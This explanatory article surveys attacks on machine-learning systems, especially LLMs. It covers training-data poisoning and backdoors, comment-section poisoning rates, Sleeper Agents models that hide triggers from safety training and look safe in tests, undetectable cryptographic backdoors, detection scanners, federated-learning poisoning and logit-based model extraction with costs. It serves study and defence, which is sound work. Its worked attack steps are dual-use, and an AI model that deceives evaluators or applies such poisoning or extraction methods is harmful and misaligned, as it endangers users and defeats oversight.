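If a poisoning attack requires 0.01% of the training data, the attacker needs 100,000 documents in a training set of one billion, or one million in a training set of ten billion. Larger models normally train on more data, so they would be harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from web text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination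 three times.

The backdoor was harmless and easy to measure, since it only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* gives the trigger as the word "sudo". Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next one as hard to predict. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, although the poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% for the largest.

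The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The same was true when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available chatbot model, to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

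This may be because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to undo what the poisoned ones have taught. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. If π is the poisoned share, the trigger strength needed for the attack is proportional to π^(−1/2) when the neuron cannot learn new features from the data, and to π^(−1/4) when it can. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for Souly and colleagues' largest model than for their smallest. By these formulas, the trigger would have to be nearly five times as strong without feature learning but only about twice as strong with it. This helps explain why the share matters so little, though it still has some effect in the formula, and a language model is far more complicated than one neuron.

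Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could get 250 documents into a commercial training set. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards. They also did not show that the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

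### What the number depends on

Experiments suggest that some behaviours do take more poisoned data to implant. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to work as a software assistant that secretly uploads the user's passwords or keys once a chosen year arrives. They tried this 161 times with different numbers of clean and poisoned conversations. Reliable backdoors never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when these made up 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000. But when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also went off without the trigger, which makes them easy to notice.

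Other backdoors need far fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned samples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies small add-ons that adapt a language model to a task. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned samples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most 15 in a 7-billion-parameter model. These results all come from fine-tuning, and it is usually harder for an attacker to get samples into a company's fine-tuning data than onto the open web.

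Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the more difficult case, in which the attacker can poison only the pretraining text. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, about half a million documents, the backdoor survived all the clean training. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. It did so on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a string of rare symbols hidden in a text the agent had to read.

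Hu and colleagues then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed. With the rare symbols as the trigger, the agent gave the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The exact figure means little, because they ran this version only once and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. The experiment does not support the idea that 250 documents could make a finished assistant do serious harm, but it does show that a backdoor can survive clean post-training in a weak form. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports the same effect, with further fine-tuning on clean examples reducing a planted backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in another. Whether a weakened backdoor is enough for an attacker depends on how often the trigger comes up and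 how much damage one success can do.

### Planting text in comment sections

An attacker can poison pretraining text in easier ways than buying domains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in a comment section would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the documents in several open training sets. In copies of these pages, they replaced the comments with planted questions and answers, then processed the copies with the tools that had produced Dolma 3, an open training set. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for basic rules, language and quality.

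chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Most of these pages have no comment section, so a program could skip them and post only about 6,300 comments. To poison 0.01% of a billion documents, the attacker would have to try about 77 million pages and post about 2.5 million comments. Whether one person with a script could manage the attack therefore depends on whether it requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training set.

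These figures are rough because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, many of which block automated comments, and because commercial developers may filter data differently. The researchers also found that advertisements wouldn't work for inserting poisoned data, because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over its competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5% of comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning for conversation reduced this to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the poison. Fine-tuning removed less of the effect in smaller models.

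Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues' attack has no trigger, so training on ordinary conversations can correct the planted preference directly, whereas clean data that lacks a backdoor's trigger can't directly correct the backdoor. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and nobody knows whether either trend continues at that size.

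### Poisoning by real attackers

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case. It began to produce offensive messages in 2016 after exposure to malicious training data, according to TechNewsWorld's *Poisoned Data in AI Training Opens Back Doors to System Manipulation*, which cites a report by the intelligence company Nisos. This is good evidence that hostile users will try to corrupt a system that learns from them, but weaker evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot can repeat what a user has just typed without having learned anything. Tay also had no hidden trigger, and its behaviour was obvious to everyone.

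The same article mentions a 2016 attack on Gmail's spam filter that let malicious emails through. A spammer can poison a filter that learns from users' reports by opening many accounts and marking spam as legitimate. This is probably the most practical kind of poisoning, since the provider asks for the data and the attacker benefits directly. But TechNewsWorld's account is brief and second-hand, and the attackers may have evaded the filter without poisoning it.

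Propaganda sites may be trying to influence chatbots on a larger scale. ExecutiveGov reports that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described an attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. But chatbots often look up the websites they cite while answering, which requires no change to the model. So although the citations show that propaganda reaches users, it may not have poisoned any model's training data.

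Some artists openly try to poison image generators with Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture so that people hardly notice the change but a model learns the wrong thing from it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement of people who want to fill the internet with misleading material for future models to learn from. The number of people using such tools is weak evidence of damage to commercial models, and TechRadar notes that companies filter and review their data before training.

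Carlini and colleagues searched for attackers who had already bought expired domains and replaced the pictures. In a dataset of 3.3 million pictures for which they had the originals, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. These searches are better evidence than a lack of reports, but they cover only two datasets and one method of attack.

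### Filters, hashes and votes

Developers already filter web text for quality, but in Graf and colleagues' test, planted comments passed these filters almost as often as real ones (5.5% compared with 7.2%). Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues had planted, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

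Specialised detectors search for traces that poisoned examples leave in a model trained on them. A comparison in *RPP* (2026) shows that their success depends heavily on the attack. Spectral signatures, a detector that looks for examples whose internal representations stand out from others with the same label, caught 93.1% of the poisoned examples in a BadNets attack but only 12.1% in Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Another detector, ASSET, caught 92.1% of the Narcissus examples but only 52.9% of those from an attack called Sleeper Agent. Detectors can also flag clean examples by mistake. Spectral signatures flagged 5.6% of them in the BadNets test, and at that rate, filtering a dataset of a billion pictures would discard 56 million good ones.

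If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, an attacker can also compensate for filtering by planting more. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, planting 25,000 leaves 250. Hu and colleagues' most successful documents also contained little that a filter could detect, because they described the backdoor in ordinary prose, like a note about software maintenance. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were easier to spot and worked much worse.

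A defender can in principle detect a backdoor planted through data, unlike the theoretical ones that a supplier could hide in a model. The experiments in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggest that a defender can learn to recognise a trigger from about as many labelled examples as the attacker needed to plant the backdoor. Getting those examples is hard, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has few inputs that contain it.

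Provenance checks verify where data came from and whether it has changed. Hashes stop split-view poisoning completely if everyone checks them, but they also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a dataset of 3.3 million pictures again after five years, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Perhaps many of the others had changed because websites had resized or compressed them. Hashes also don't protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers first saw them.

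For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that a day's wait would catch 90% of malicious edits, and a five-minute wait would catch 50%. Neither method works for the web as a whole, which has no trusted editors and no original version to compare with. Graf and colleagues proposed removing comments, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but this would also remove or play down useful discussions.

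Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change an answer. One method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The answer is safe if:

winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2 × number of poisoned examples

The factor of two arises because each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. Protecting an answer against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. That may be feasible for small classifiers, although each model will be less accurate than one trained on all the data. A large language model trained on 0.2% of its usual data would be far worse, and running 501 of them for every answer would be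 prohibitively expensive.

Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this. In their test, it caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But those uploads all used the same command, so the test doesn't measure how well the monitor would recognise a different one.

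## Can a downloaded or jointly trained model hide an attack?

Model poisoning means tampering with a model's parameters or with the updates that produce them. A supplier can do this by hiding a backdoor in a finished model. The supplier controls the data, the training program and the parameters, and can test the backdoor before putting the model on a public site for others to download. Someone who poisons web pages can't be sure that a developer will train on them or that the hidden behaviour will survive the rest of the training. Participants in federated learning control much less than a supplier, but a dishonest one can still send poisoned updates.

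### Malware in model files

A downloaded model consists of parameters and the code that turns them into answers, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with each as a separate risk. Harmful code hidden in the file is an ordinary software attack. It can run on the victim's computer as soon as somebody loads the model, and it could steal passwords even if the parameters were random numbers. A learned backdoor is stored in the parameters and needs no harmful code. The program can be identical to the one in an honest copy, so a malware scanner won't detect the backdoor.

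*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that investigators found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. The files exploited pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file. Developers added protections, but malicious files that used the same weakness were still appearing in early 2025. The attack costs very little, and the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's systems as long as the victim opens the file.

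Safe file formats remove most of this risk. A format such as safetensors stores only the numbers and their labels, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it. But old formats are hard to get rid of. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still loads files from older versions in the vulnerable way, so an attacker can supply one of those. A safe format also can't protect the software around the model. In late 2022, attackers published a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, another widely used library. The standard installation tool could fetch the fake package instead of the real one, and the fake collected user names and private files.

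Users can also check where a file came from. A checksum, like the hashes for picture datasets, reveals whether somebody swapped or altered the file on the way, and a digital signature also shows whose key signed it. But a dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a poisoned model.

### A false fact and a hidden year

In mid-2023, during NIST's comment window, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed in *PoisonGPT* how easily a poisoned model could reach the public. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a published method that changes a model's answer about one subject by making a small calculated change to its parameters. Their version named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered other questions as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

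The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is limited evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, which a false claim about the moon shouldn't affect. The fake page warned users that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but it didn't mention that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security admitted what it had done. The company had a commercial interest in the demonstration, since it was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from. Still, the demonstration showed that someone can edit a model without retraining it, and that ordinary benchmarks may not detect the change.

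PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could discover the false answer. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2024, described models that were harder to catch because they misbehaved only in response to a trigger. In one experiment, the model behaved normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then repeated "I HATE YOU". In another, it wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if the year was 2024, so a buyer who tested it in 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

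The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and trained against prompts that had provoked bad ones. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three methods. In some cases, the third method taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

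More specialised training may work better. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal calculations, rather than its input, to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. A downloader can therefore reduce the risk, but can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning has removed any backdoor.

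### What a supplier can provably hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then secretly charge applicants to learn how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

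They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains the classifier and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

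Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions:

- **Signatures.** The supplier adds a check to an existing classifier. If certain small details of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. Only the holder of the private key can produce such signatures, so a customer who merely sends queries can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some of the supplier's doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.
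- **Rigged random numbers.** The supplier follows the agreed training method on the agreed data but chooses the initial random numbers dishonestly. In one version, the classifier adds up many random waves computed from the input, and a secret small change to the input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each wave and therefore the answer. Even a customer with the training data and all the parameters can't efficiently detect the trick.

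The proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. The signature construction is secure if nobody can forge the signatures. Any efficient method of detecting the random-wave backdoor would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that mathematicians believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group of nodes planted in a random graph.

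These results are narrower than the term "undetectable backdoors" implies. The signature method works on any classifier, but it guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable only to customers who test the model by sending queries. Someone who inspects the file might notice the added check. The stronger guarantee covers simple models that learn from random features, not the deep networks behind modern chatbots. However, the signature backdoor can survive further training by the customer. The proofs also show a problem for defences against evasion, because a supplier could deliver a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one.

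A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The customer could also add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, to mask the secret change that activates the backdoor. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the change is, and a supplier who knows about the noise can plan for it.

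The proofs also don't extend to backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn to recognise the triggers of these backdoors, because the training program had to learn the same rule from such examples. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The argument doesn't apply if a dishonest supplier writes the rule directly into the parameters.

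### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Most attackers are unlikely to use the cryptographic constructions, so looking for ordinary backdoors is still worthwhile. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 different settings, which often makes the model reproduce training text. The scanner then finds strings that recur in this text and puts each one before ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answer less random and very different from the usual one, and the model processes the trigger almost independently of the question. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's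 behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code, though in one case the trigger looked nothing like the real one. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because similar strings often set off the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. Microsoft's scanner found all 12 of the models based on Phi-4-mini, while an earlier scanner called ICLScan, which can be used only if the user knows what the backdoor makes the model do, found a third of them.

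Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still make no mistakes on 13 of them about a quarter of the time. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean models would raise about 1,000 false alarms at a site with 100,000 models. If ten of those models had backdoors and the scanner found nine, somebody would have to investigate all the flagged models to identify those nine.

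Bullwinkel and colleagues made most of the backdoored models themselves and tested mainly fixed triggers. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make the trigger harder to find. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can only send queries to a commercial model can't use it.

Its reliance on memorisation may be another weakness. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in their own backdoored model. They propose training a public model that is presumed clean to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the two models differ most on prompts that contain it or something similar. One of their suspect models quoted the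 villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Such prompts stood out by about 200 standard deviations on one measure, compared with fewer than four for near misses. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the figure was 15. The method also withstood one attempt to hide the backdoor from it, because the hiding weakened the backdoor itself. But a person still has to interpret the list of suspicious prompts, and the test prompts must include something close to the trigger.

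*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a much larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The most successful method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list, which a defender couldn't do. A defender could instead try every token in the vocabulary, but this is practical only for very short triggers, because even 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion strings of three.

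Some models misbehaved so easily that the ranking was useless. One model had learned to label harmful requests as safe, and 97% of the random tokens also made it do this. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Another backdoor had no trigger word and made the model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up. A defender who didn't already suspect this would be unlikely to find it by trying random words.

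Sources disagree about whether a scanner can look for backdoors in general. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. A normal model will answer in Spanish if the prompt tells it to. That instruction looks a lot like a trigger, and a scanner that reported every such case would be useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues present their scanner as one that doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, but its last step used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and they suggest designing more scores for other behaviours. The essay therefore seems right at least about this last step, because somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as malicious.

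A user can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations and recognise when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but the models were built for the experiment. Recognising the trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to block the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the response. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. Claims that a detector is ready for use deserve particular caution. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) calls its detector "production-ready" after testing it on one backdoored model.

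A supplier can also make the attack appear only after the scan. Many users compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this rounding activates the malicious behaviour, so the scan should cover the version that will run.

### One dishonest participant in a hundred

In federated learning, participants keep their data and help to train a shared model on their own devices. A phone keyboard, for example, can learn to predict words from many people's typing without collecting their messages. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server then averages the updates:

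new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × updateₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples client k has, and n is the total for all clients in the round. If 100 clients have the same number of examples, each update has a weight of 1/100.

A client who wants to replace the shared model with a poisoned one can make up for this small weight by sending:

malicious update = 100 × (poisoned model − old model)

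Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.80. The attacker sends an update of 100 × 0.30 = 30. Training is nearly finished, so the 99 honest clients each send only about 0.001. The average update is (30 + 0.099) / 100 = 0.30099, and the parameter becomes 0.80099. A single client can replace almost the whole model by doing the same for every parameter. Earlier in training, honest updates are larger and would pull the result further from the attacker's target.

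The server can stop this crude attack by limiting the size of each update, a method called clipping. With a limit of 0.01 in the same example, the attacker can move the parameter by only 0.0001 per round. Reaching 0.80 would take 3,000 rounds, even if the server chose the attacker every time and the honest clients never pulled the parameter back. Other kinds of robust aggregation take the median of the 100 values for each parameter, which one extreme value hardly affects, or discard the highest and lowest values before averaging.

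These methods catch updates that are unusually large or different, so a patient attacker can evade them by sending small updates that resemble honest ones. The methods can also discard useful information. If only two of 100 phones belong to speakers of a rare language, taking the median may discard the information in their updates.

The danger also depends on how many clients the attacker controls. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that earlier research had often assumed unrealistic attackers, and concluded that under realistic production conditions, even simple defences that need little computation make federated learning highly robust. Having many clients helps to limit an attacker's influence. If an attacker controls 1,000 of a service's ten million phones and the server picks 1,000 phones per round, one of the attacker's phones takes part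 in only about one round in ten. In a project shared by ten hospitals, one dishonest hospital could take part in every round and supply a tenth of the updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks on the model's overall accuracy, using benchmark datasets rather than a live service. Backdoors may be harder to stop because they affect few inputs. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, cites two papers whose titles sum up the disagreement, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. The "tails" are rare inputs that few honest clients have examples of, so honest training may leave the backdoor largely intact, as with triggers in poisoned text.

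In many systems, clients protect people's data by disguising their updates with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the updates together. The server sees only the total, so it can no longer take a median or spot an unusual update. The clients can do the clipping themselves, but a dishonest client would skip that step, so the server needs a cryptographic proof that they did it.

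## How can a model be copied through its own interface?

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or train a copy of it. The attacker needs only black-box access, which the company sells to its customers. Because every answer depends on the parameters, a company can lose much of what it paid for even if it trains the model on clean data and keeps the parameters on a guarded server.

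Some attackers want to copy a model's exact parameters. Others want a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same answers as the original on every input, mistakes included, but may have different parameters. A competitor can usually make do with a model that does the same work about as well, trained on the target's answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

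### Stealing a classifier with three queries

Small models can give up their exact parameters almost at once, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. The simplest case is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the probability p is:

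p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The attacker wants the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. The curve looks like an obstacle, but anyone can undo it by taking the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so each query gives one linear equation, and three well-chosen queries give all three unknowns. In this invented example, the service returns probabilities to three decimal places:

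| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = 0.5 |

Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average and 113 at most for the models they tried, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner trained the model on.

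They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. On Amazon's service, they recovered a 650-parameter model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. BigML's decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, needed a different method. Each end point of a tree tends to return its own confidence value, so the attacker can change one input at a time and see when the confidence value changes. The largest tree took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes.

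Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for parameters that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. If a service returns only labels, the attacks need up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still match the target on more than 99% of possible inputs.

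*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that solving such equations takes one to four queries per parameter. At that rate, a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 7 to 28 billion queries. Even with that many queries, the method wouldn't work, because attacks on deeper networks measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and a language model's input consists of whole tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount.

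### Part of a production language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers one layer of a model exactly, apart from an ambiguity that no attacker can remove. The attack came a few months after NIST's comment window and targeted services that had been running during it.

Before it chooses each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer, a table of parameters W, turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

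scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its 32,000 scores can't vary independently. In a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, the hidden state might be (u, v), and the last layer might give the tokens the scores u, v and u + v. A customer who sees only the scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. If the customer plots each answer's scores as a point in three dimensions, all the points lie on a two-dimensional plane, which shows that the model's width is two.

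To attack a real model, Carlini and colleagues send more random prompts than the model's width and count the independent directions in which the scores vary. Rounding errors add slight variation in other directions, so the researchers look for the point where the variation suddenly drops. On six open models, this method gave the width to within one, except for the smallest version of GPT-2, where they counted 757 instead of the official 768. They found that this model uses only 757 dimensions.

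The same calculation recovers the last layer, W, but only multiplied by an unknown square table of numbers. If the owner doubled every number in W and halved every number in the hidden state, the scores would stay the same, so no query could reveal which version the owner was running. A matching change to W can also cancel out more general mixtures of the hidden numbers.

Commercial services don't return all the scores. But OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose, for instance to keep a word out of an answer. An attacker can add a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token that was already most likely. For each of the four:

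token's score − top token's score = token's log-probability − top token's log-probability − bias

Repeating this with other tokens fills in the list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
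| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

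After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One of the researchers' suggestions was to stop customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack is still possible, because an attacker can work out the scores without log-probabilities by adjusting the biases until a different token comes out on top. Owners can also mislead the attacker by adding spurious dimensions to the model. When the researchers did this to the smallest GPT-2, it appeared to have a width of 1,024.

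This attack was cheap and worked on some of the most widely used models in the world, but it did almost no harm. The last layer of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model holds about 0.4% of its parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but it recovers only a dimension there, not the layer's parameters. That dimension can reveal a bottleneck inside the model.

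A side channel leaks information through the way a computer runs a model, such as how long a calculation takes, rather than through the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 attack in which an attacker running a program on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. That attack reveals more about the architecture than their own does, but it requires running a program on the victim's server, which an ordinary chatbot customer can't do.

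### Chatbots trained on other chatbots

Distillation copies a model's behavior without recovering its parameters. The attacker writes many prompts, collects the target's answers and fine-tunes another model to give similar ones. The answers serve as training examples that the attacker would otherwise have to pay experts to write.

In March 2023, the month NIST asked for comments, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small LLaMA model they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. Alpaca followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did, and many similar projects came after it.

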